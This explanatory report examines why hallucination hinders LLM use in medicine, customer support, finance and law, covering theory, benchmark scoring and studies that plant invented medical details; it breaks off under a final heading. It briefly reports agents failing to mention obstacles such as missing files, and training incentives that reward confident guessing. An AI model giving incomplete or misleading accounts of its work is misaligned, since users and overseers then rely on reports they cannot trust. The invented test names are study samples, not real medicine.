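# Why hallucination is considered a major obstacle to using language models for medical records, customer support, financial analysis and legal advice

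## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it to summarise documents, answer questions and draft letters. Some of its output reads as fact but is false, or has no basis in the material the user supplied. Such output is usually called hallucination.

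Suppose a 52-year-old man is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. His forty-page record lists amitriptyline, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe in low doses for nerve pain, but doesn't say why it was prescribed. A doctor asks an LLM to summarize the record and gets six clear lines, beginning "52-year-old man with a history of depression, admitted with pneumonia". The record never mentions depression. The diagnosis is plausible given the drug and is written in the same tone as the rest of the summary, so a doctor who hasn't read the full record has no reason to question it. The claim can then be copied into a referral letter and from there into another hospital's files.

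In January 2024, Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models*, called hallucination "arguably the biggest hindrance" to deploying LLMs safely in systems that affect people's lives. They named medical records, customer support, financial analysis and legal advice as uses where it is especially alarming. Judging that claim requires a basic understanding of how LLMs work and a few defined terms.

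### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response y is a product, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, set out in compact form:

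p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor measures only how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the resulting statement is true. If the input mentions amitriptyline and the model has just written "a history of", "depression" is a likely next word even if the man was never depressed.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of texts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that these texts give the model only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Developers next train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then adjust it towards responses that human raters prefer. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes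 these later stages as turning a program that continues text into one that follows instructions. They do not remove hallucination, partly because the usual tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The input to a language model is called the prompt. It can be a single question, or it can include an instruction, a forty-page record and an entire earlier conversation. The prompt's contents greatly affect how anyone can check the result.

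When a model summarises a document supplied in the prompt, a reader who has the document can check the summary against it line by line. Extractive summaries consist of sentences lifted from the original, while abstractive summaries use fresh wording. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that abstractive summaries are more prone to hallucination, because a paraphrase can alter or add information. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises hospitals to ask suppliers of AI scribes, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which kind of summary their product produces. NHS England also expects that a product that only transcribes speech, and whose transcript staff can easily verify, will probably not count as a medical device, while one that uses generative AI to summarise probably will.

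When the prompt contains no document, the model answers from memory, using only what training left in its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that fix its probabilities. Nobody can trace a sentence back to its source through those numbers, so checking the sentence requires an outside authority. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, treats this task differently from summarising. Judges may use AI to summarise large bodies of text if they take care over accuracy. The guidance does not recommend AI for legal research, except as a reminder of material that the judge would recognise as correct, and even then the judge should check it against an authoritative legal source.

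Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lies between these two. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. If the system displays the passages, a reader can trace the answer back to them. RAG is prominent among the remedies that Tonmoy and colleagues survey, but it can still fail in several ways. The search may miss the relevant passage or return one on a related subject. Even when the prompt contains accurate passages, the answer may not reflect them, a problem Tonmoy and colleagues mention in describing one proposed fix.

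### Hallucination, omission and grounding

In this report, the source is the text the model must work from, such as a patient record, call transcript, company filing or court decision. A hallucination is output that reads as fact but is false or has no support in the source or the world.

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source or the prompt. Huang and colleagues give the example of a summary in which the Nile rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when in the original passage it rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that is not in the source and may be false. The pneumonia patient's depression is extrinsic, but it would have been intrinsic if his record had included the words "no psychiatric history".

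These terms come from older research on translation and summarising, and authors now define them differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" only for output inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for anything the input contradicts or fails to support. Agnimo and colleagues do the same. Under these definitions, the invented depression would be intrinsic. For Kalai and colleagues, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt and extrinsic ones contradict the training data or external reality. The definitions above follow the older division, because someone checking a summary needs to know whether a line conflicts with the document or is missing from it. Published rates may not be comparable, because teams may have counted different things.

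Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether truth matters. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", they class the answer as a hallucination because it departs from the input, even though it is true. A model whose training data stop in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the site of the latest summer games, and they do not class that as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. This report does count the Tokyo answer, because a customer who acts on an outdated answer loses as much money as one who acts on an invented one.

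The Paris answer is a stranger case, but cases like it matter in medicine. Suppose the pneumonia patient really had been treated for depression at twenty. The summary would be true but would still misreport the record, and a doctor reading it would think a colleague had written the diagnosis down. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), whether such an addition is a fault depends on the task. A faithful summary should contain nothing beyond its input, while open-ended conversation may need additions.

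An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out, such as the patient's penicillin allergy. It is counted separately from hallucination but can do as much damage, and readers are even less likely to notice it because there is no wrong sentence to catch. Measures that reduce one can increase the other. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the UK medicines and medical devices regulator's report on a February 2025 workshop, describes a RAG tool that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines and withholds an answer when it finds nothing relevant. In 333 tests it produced no major hallucinations, but in 35 it wrongly reported that it lacked the information. The developers also ran an ordinary GPT model on 80 tests, and it produced six major hallucinations and no omissions.

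Abstention means withholding an answer or replying that the information is not available. Grounding means tying each statement in the output to a passage in a source. The line about depression would not be grounded, because no passage supports it. Grounding establishes only that a statement agrees with the source, so if the record itself is wrong, a perfectly grounded summary will be wrong too.

### The argument, premise by premise

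Tonmoy and colleagues make their case in the opening lines of a survey whose real business is to classify more than thirty-two techniques for reducing hallucination. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. LLMs produce text that looks factual and is ungrounded.
2. They do so for three reasons: they extrapolate from biases in their training data, they misinterpret ambiguous prompts, and they modify information so that it fits the input on the surface.
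3. In medical records, customer support, financial analysis and legal advice, small errors can do harm.
4. Readers cannot easily tell the ungrounded text from the rest.
5. Hallucination is therefore a hindrance to safe deployment, arguably the biggest.

Few people would dispute the opening premise, but the causes need more explanation than the survey's single sentence gives them. The guidance for judges illustrates bias in training data: models' answers about the law often draw heavily on American and historic law, so an English litigant may get an answer that would have been correct in Ohio. An ambiguous prompt is a request with several reasonable readings that have different correct answers, such as a question about "last year's revenue" at a company whose financial year ends in June. The surface-fit cause is the vaguest. Alansari and Luqman, who repeat the list almost unchanged in 2025,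 reword this cause as altering information to suit the "perceived intent" of the input. On that reading, it would cover a model that answers as though a false premise, an untrue statement built into the user's question or document, were true.

The conclusion does not depend on having the causes right, because LLMs are hazardous if they produce convincing falsehoods in settings where falsehoods do harm. The causes do matter for choosing a remedy. For example, clearer prompts would help with ambiguity but not with a model that learned the wrong country's law.

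The survey supports its premise about harm less well than its other premises. It states that "small errors could lead to harm" but describes no incident or injured person and gives no error rate. Its claim that hallucination is the "biggest hindrance" has even weaker support. For this, the survey cites a 2023 page on the website of Vinija Jain, one of its authors, and does not compare hallucination with other hindrances such as leaks of confidential data. Alansari and Luqman's restatement names the same four uses, also without a case or a measurement. The claim of harm is plausible but needs evidence from elsewhere.

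*A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) groups finance, healthcare and law together because work in them relies on long professional training, carries high legal risk and leads to decisions that directly affect people's health, money and rights. These are good reasons for choosing those three fields, but most of them fit customer support poorly, and the survey does not include it in the group. A wrong answer about a refund usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, but the person who receives it may have no professional at hand to question it.

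The survey's wording also obscures a difference between the uses. It describes three of the four as summarising medical records, support conversations and financial analysis reports, where there is a source that somebody could consult. The legal use, which it describes only by its failure, "providing erroneous legal advice", may involve no source at all. A summary of a support call also goes to an employee, whereas a customer support chatbot answers customers directly. The same rate of hallucination could be tolerable in one of these arrangements and unacceptable in another.

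Tonmoy and colleagues describe hallucinated output as appearing factual, which implies that readers cannot easily recognize it. Huang and colleagues state outright that the responses are so convincing and human-like that hallucinations are hard to detect, which complicates deployment. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of scoring a model's uncertainty on four benchmarks and found that the link between high uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Their three models were small and already old, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026, but it is evidence against assuming that a confidence score will reliably flag hallucinations.

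### What "obstacle" can mean

Calling hallucination an obstacle to using LLMs could mean that it keeps them out of these fields altogether. Adoption figures and the reasons organisations give for holding back would test that claim, but it is already false in finance and medicine. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reports in *GenAI*, published for 2026, that its members most commonly use generative AI to summarise text and extract information from it. NHS England keeps a national registry of AI scribe suppliers for hospitals that want to buy. The more modest claim that hallucination slows adoption or confines it to internal work may still be true.

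A more defensible version of the argument is that hallucination prevents deployment without human checking. Official practice largely assumes this. NHS England tells hospitals to make sure that users review and approve an AI scribe's output before it is used further, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance requires judges to check AI-supplied information before relying on it, and FINRA suggests human review of outputs, with regular checks for errors. Some participants in the MHRA's workshop proposed sorting medical uses into three tiers. They put clinical documentation and summarising in a "caution zone", for use under supervision, and reserved "no-go" for settings where an error could be severe and the software should never run without human oversight. They put administrative support and patient engagement in a "safe zone", though including patient engagement is questionable because patients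 are less able than clinicians to spot a false statement.

Rules of this kind reflect what regulators fear, but they do not show how often unreviewed output is wrong or how serious the errors are. That requires error rates from realistic work, with serious errors counted separately from trivial ones. Preferably, those rates would be compared with those of the people who would otherwise do the job, since doctors and analysts also make mistakes in their notes.

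Tonmoy and colleagues use the phrase "safely deploying", which suggests the stronger claim that hallucination endangers people even when somebody checks the output. This claim depends almost entirely on whether readers can spot the errors. If they can, review solves the problem, though it takes some time. Participants in the MHRA workshop were doubtful about review, warning that even experienced reviewers may miss errors and that reviewing can take a lot of resources. They also worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two kinds of evidence would help test the claim: experiments that give reviewers output with known errors and count how many they catch, and incidents in which a false statement got past a responsible person and reached a patient's file, a customer, an investor or a court.

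## The birthday question: why training makes a model guess

Whether a reviewer can catch a hallucination depends partly on what caused it. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

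Any one of these answers would pass for a fact. Most people ask only once, so they would not see the disagreement, which is the only sign that the model is guessing. The researchers also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each invented a different one. ChatGPT named the right university but gave a date that was off by a year. DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard and Llama placed it at MIT, and both gave dates several years too late.

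Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes errors like these likely and that later training, which could remove them, tends to reward guessing instead.

### From writing an answer to judging one

Kalai and colleagues start their argument about pre-training with an easier task than writing, which is to label a finished statement, such as "Kalai's birthday is 3 July", as valid or wrong. They call this the Is-It-Valid problem. A program that reliably writes correct answers must already favour valid statements over wrong ones. Writing is therefore at least as hard as labelling, and a program must make mistakes in writing where labelling is impossible.

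They make the link exact by turning the language model itself into a labeller:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For one person's birthday, E holds 364 wrong dates, and V holds the right date and "I don't know".
2. Build a test. Half of its items come from the training data, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and half are random members of E.
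3. Look up the probability that the model gives each item. If it is higher than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, label the item valid. Otherwise label it an error.
4. Count the wrong labels.

For any pre-trained model, the following then holds:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for Is-It-Valid).
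- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For a birthday it is 2/364, or about 0.005.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the 1/|E| line and the share of real text that those statements make up.

Each error above the line has a probability greater than 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all errors are above it, the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. If the valid statements that the model wrongly puts below the line make up a fifth of real text, a well-calibrated model must also place about a fifth of its probability below the line. The valid statements there have a very small total probability, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 in the bound appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

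If a model labels 10% of birthday statements wrongly and its δ is 0.02, it must produce errors at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.02 of the time, or about 17%. A model that knew nothing about birthdays would label the statements at chance and get half of them wrong, which would raise the bound to nearly 100%.

A model can avoid the bound only if δ is large, and pre-training tends to keep it small. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that occurs. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the line, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to close the gap. A well-calibrated model that has not learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, and the program then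 has to pick one.

Some errors have causes other than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering "2" or "3" in each of ten trials when the correct answer is 1. Models receive text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Better models can remove errors of this sort, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a stranger's birthday.

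### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) estimates how many birthdays a model will be missing, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method estimates how often something new will turn up from the share of observations that are of things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are the only sighting of that species, Turing's estimate is that about 20% of her next sightings will be of species new to her.

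Suppose that training data mention birthdays 100 million times and that 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. This 20% share of single mentions indicates that about 20% of further birthday questions from the same mix will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. No rule connects a name with a date, so the model can only guess, and one guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts just after pre-training, even if it remembers some of the dates that appeared once.

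The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With sr for the share of facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For the 100 million mentions, this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus the calibration gap. With only a million mentions, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed rate falls below 8%, so the familiar 20% figure applies to very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher one from the same assumptions.

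The theory assumes that the training data contain no mistakes, that each fact has one fixed wording, and that users ask about the same things the training data discuss. Relaxing any of these assumptions would probably add errors. The theory also treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user left unsaid.

Two other limits matter more for the four uses that Tonmoy and colleagues named. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references to books and articles, because most publications appear many times, in other works' bibliographies, in indexes and on their authors' web pages. Leading court decisions probably appear many times too. Models still invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one reason.

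The theorem's other limit is that it doesn't explain false statements in summaries of supplied documents, such as the depression a model invented for the pneumonia patient. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must add such statements, since a program could check each statement against the source and drop those that fail. Errors in medical, call and financial summaries therefore need a different explanation, and in principle they are easier to prevent than wrong birthdays.

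### Why guessing survives later training

After pre-training, developers could train a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues think the scoring of the field's benchmarks discourages this. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank one with the same knowledge that abstains when it lacks an answer.

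Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

A ranking affects models if developers choose between versions by their scores or train on the same questions with the same marking. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes the second practice with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that developers also use in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever responses earn a reward. A response without the right number earns nothing, even if it is an honest "I can't solve this". The paper connects this incentive with an earlier result in which such training led to hallucination in the use of software tools. Kalai and colleagues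 argue from incentives and do not retrain a model under different marking, so how much hallucination the marking causes remains uncertain.

### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. The average score from answering is

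p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, since it gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average. At 80% it should abstain, because answering would cost it a point on average. A blind guess at a birthday would cost nearly nine.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40. The other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. The penalty decides which of them looks better:

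| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual marking) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

India's JEE entrance exam has penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that test-makers should announce the threshold and build it into the main benchmarks, because a few specialist hallucination tests cannot outweigh dozens of popular ones that reward guessing. If the threshold is announced, developers don't have to guess how cautious their model should be, and the same model can answer freely at t = 0.5 and hold back at t = 0.9.

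*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial RAG products with a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile from 80% confidence. It deliberately doesn't tell the products this threshold, so their scores reflect how cautious each one is as sold. This is closer to how a hospital or bank would use them, since staff are unlikely to add a scoring rule to every question.

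The remedy works only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Agnimo and colleagues found only a weak link between uncertainty scores and hallucination, which is a reason to doubt that it does. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can adjust their caution to a stated threshold.

Caution also leads models to decline questions they should answer, though these needless refusals can be greatly reduced, even in small models. *Know2Guess* (2026) is a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with ones a model ought to decline. On it, the small model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B, which is only slightly larger, needlessly declined under 6% and still declined 92% of the questions it should have.

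### What the training data get wrong

The bound assumes perfect training data, but real data contain many errors. A model that learns to predict text also learns popular misconceptions, because a claim repeated on thousands of web pages is a likely continuation. These errors are among the easier ones to reduce afterwards, since developers can find out which misconceptions are common. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

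Uneven coverage is harder to correct. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes models that responded to prompts in Arabic with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where local foods, drinks and names would have fitted. These responses aren't false statements, but the same bias towards whatever dominates the data produces false statements when a question has a correct local answer, as when a model answers a litigant in England with American law.

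Frequent patterns can also override a document that the user has supplied. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), McKenna, Li and colleagues gave models a premise and asked whether a second statement followed from it. The models were more likely to say yes when the second statement had probably appeared in their training data, even after the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated one. To summarize a document faithfully, a model has to judge whether the document supports each statement. In effect, these models were often judging whether the statement was true instead.

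The models in that experiment are now long out of date, and later findings are more mixed. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) put wrong figures into documents on subjects such as drug dosages. Models that could give the right answer on their own adopted the document's error more than 60% of the time. They were more likely to keep their own answer when the document's figure was far off or when they had assigned their own answer a high probability. Models seem to favour memory over the document mainly where the usual pattern is strong. This is worrying for medical records, which matter most where a patient departs from that pattern. If a record gives nerve pain as the reason for amitriptyline, a model that writes "depression" in its summary has followed the usual pattern and misstated why this patient takes the drug.

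### When a name is familiar

Models sometimes say they don't know, so something inside them must separate the questions they answer from the ones they decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for it by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They tested their account by switching parts of that activity on and off.

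The researchers found that the model declines by default because certain internal signals lead it to reply that it can't answer. These signals stay active unless something, such as a familiar name, suppresses them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activated signals for a known person, the default switched off, and the model answered basketball. When they asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the default stayed on and the model declined. They then artificially switched on the known-person signals while asking about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess.

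The same thing can happen without anyone interfering. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper by other people. Recognising his name had switched off the refusal, although the model lacked the fact needed to answer. This would also explain the birthday answers, since Kalai has published widely and his birthday is obscure. However, nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 works this way, and the experiments cover a handful of prompts in one small model.

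Some evidence from larger models fits this account. For *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues used the same question templates to ask late-2025 models about obscure real artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate on the real ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains nothing about the invented items but just enough about the obscure real ones to make a guess seem worthwhile.

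If that is right, the most dangerous questions are about things a model has only partly learned. Professional work raises many such questions, for example about an unusual dose of a licensed drug, a minor ruling by a real judge, or a listed company's results for one quarter. A tester who asks a product about a made-up drug may see it decline to answer and then trust it too much.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

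Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion of some researchers that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. They give the example of a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly. That is consistent with the bound, which implies that a model with no errors must have a large δ. They think hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had only pre-training. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against reading their own result as proof that hallucination can't be avoided.

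Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) defend the stronger claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. In one proof, they list every possible model and every possible question, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

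These proofs do not refute the counterexample. In the proof about halting, the model has to reply yes or no, so it cannot abstain. In the proof with the lists, the "correct answers" are constructed to make the models fail, and nothing suggests that correct answers in medicine or law are like that. Mohsin and colleagues accept that a model can refuse a question, but they object that refusing leaves the model incomplete.

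That objection is sound. Both sides can agree that a model which never errs must leave some questions unanswered. A buyer needs to know how many, and how many of those the model could have answered correctly. The right balance between errors and unanswered questions also depends on the use. A customer support chatbot can pass a hard question to a member of staff, but a clinical summary that leaves out anything uncertain may omit a patient's allergy.

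### How models score in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this balance directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) designed it to penalise wrong answers and to test recall without search tools or documents. Its original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including business, health and law. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The model is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

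The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, or a threshold of t = 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is, if anything, larger than the difference in scores.

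If 79% of Fable 5.2's answers are right and its net score is 67, about 12% are wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9% or so. So when it lacked the full answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than not. With the 9-point penalty that goes with t = 0.9, the same answers would score 79 − 108 = −29. Fable 5.2 might well abstain more if the instructions announced such a penalty, but the calculation shows how much a verdict on a model depends on how heavily errors are penalized.

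Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is close behind at 8%. A model that small can't know very much, so it presumably achieves its low rate by declining to answer most questions. A low rate alone is therefore a poor reason to buy a product.

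A more accurate model is not always better at avoiding wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

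Short questions with a single answer are also easier than most professional work. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard from 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding, and had another model generate follow-up questions. Outside coding, a claim counts as hallucinated if its cited source can't be found or doesn't support it, so a true statement with a bad citation also fails. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average failure rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. The model is a year old and the questions are hard by design, so these rates are weak evidence about how the best systems of December 2026 perform.

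On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited, as did 52% of GPT-5.2's claims with search. A reviewer who clicks on a citation and finds a real paper therefore still has to check whether it supports the claim. Search helped much less with law, where Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references fell only from 45% to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose slightly. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer turned up again later in the conversation.

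Newer models increasingly work as agents that open files and carry out long tasks. For an agent, the equivalent of "I don't know" is "I couldn't do this part". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An analyst who asks for a comparison of five company filings could therefore get a confident one based on only four, with no mention of the missing filing. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

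## False details planted in patient cases: answers that follow the input

Some false answers come from errors in the question. A doctor mistypes the name of a drug, or pastes in a result that belongs to another patient, and the model bases its reply on the mistake. This is the most natural reading of the third cause that Tonmoy and colleagues name, in which a model alters information to superficially fit the input. Unlike in the birthday example, where the model lacked a fact the user wanted, the model here has to detect a false premise that the user supplied.

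### One invented detail per case

In 2025 a team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, planted such mistakes in fictional patient cases. Each case contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes two rounds of testing. The models first received the cases with no extra guidance, then with a one-line caution in the prompt that the information might be inaccurate.

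Researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, on 300 patient cases containing invented details. These included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. An answer counted as a hallucination if it accepted the invented detail as real or elaborated on it. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% for the best model to 82% for the worst. One model described "Helkand disease", which the researchers had made up.

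The caution lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44% (Medical Economics, 2025), which was not enough to make the answers safe. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, described this as cutting the errors "nearly in half", though the reduction is one third.

The researchers also tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature made little difference. If the models had accepted the invented details only by chance, this change should have removed many of the errors, so accepting the detail seems to have usually been the most probable response.

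Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that flagged every detail as doubtful would have scored perfectly. The results therefore can't show how often the caution would make a model question genuine test results, which would frustrate busy doctors.

### From a planted test to a finished answer

Suppose a doctor describes a 64-year-old woman who has been confused for two days. She has a fever, her sodium is low, and her serum neurostatin is 48, against an upper limit of 20. The doctor asks what the results suggest and what to do next.

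The model might reply that low sodium can cause confusion and needs careful correction, and that the fever could mean a brain infection. It might add that the raised neurostatin points to acute nerve-cell injury, and recommend an urgent MRI, a lumbar puncture and a repeat neurostatin test in 48 hours.

Each step follows from the text before it. The prompt presents neurostatin as a measured quantity with an upper limit, and in medical writing an explanation usually follows a result above its limit. "Neuro" and the patient's confusion both suggest nerves, so "nerve-cell injury" becomes a likely phrase. Once the model has written that, it is likely to recommend a brain scan. Nothing in this process requires the model to check whether the prompt is true.

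The answer looks medically sound because most of it is correct. The remarks about sodium are accurate, and a doctor might well order a scan and a lumbar puncture for a feverish, confused patient. The sentence about neurostatin has the same form as a correct sentence about troponin, a real blood marker of heart damage. A reviewer who looked up the recommended procedures would find them in medical textbooks.

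Grounding would not expose the invented test, because the doctor's own text mentions it. Grounding would catch the claim about nerve cells only if every interpretation also needed a medical source.

The familiar details around an invented one may make it harder for a model to detect. If so, models should do much better when a user asks about the invention directly. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, compared these two kinds of question in orthodontics, the branch of dentistry that straightens teeth. They put 100 questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty questions asked directly about something invented, 25 included an invention in a realistic clinical question, and 55 contained none.

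They then counted the answers that could change a patient's treatment, such as those describing a non-existent treatment protocol without expressing doubt. These made up 29.0% of answers to the direct questions and 24.8% of answers to the realistic ones, so placing the invented detail in a realistic question made little difference. These rates seem at odds with the HalluHard finding that models tend to abstain on invented artworks and papers. Perhaps models process an invented medical term as more familiar than an invented painting because the term is assembled from familiar parts.

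Only 1.8% of answers to the questions without a fabricated detail could have changed treatment. That contrast is weaker than it looks because, under the coding rules, a fabricated protocol counted only if the question contained a fabricated detail. Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge this and don't claim that models never invent protocols unprompted.

Almost 90% of the 500 answers contained some hallucination, mostly a citation that the researchers could not verify, but only 13% could have changed treatment. Severity depended heavily on what the question had invented. When the invented detail concerned skull measurements or the mechanics of moving teeth, 70% of answers could have changed treatment. None of the answers about invented trials or past cases were rated that serious, because the researchers classed a false study as an obstacle to checking and not as a danger to the patient.

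### Requests that the model should know are wrong

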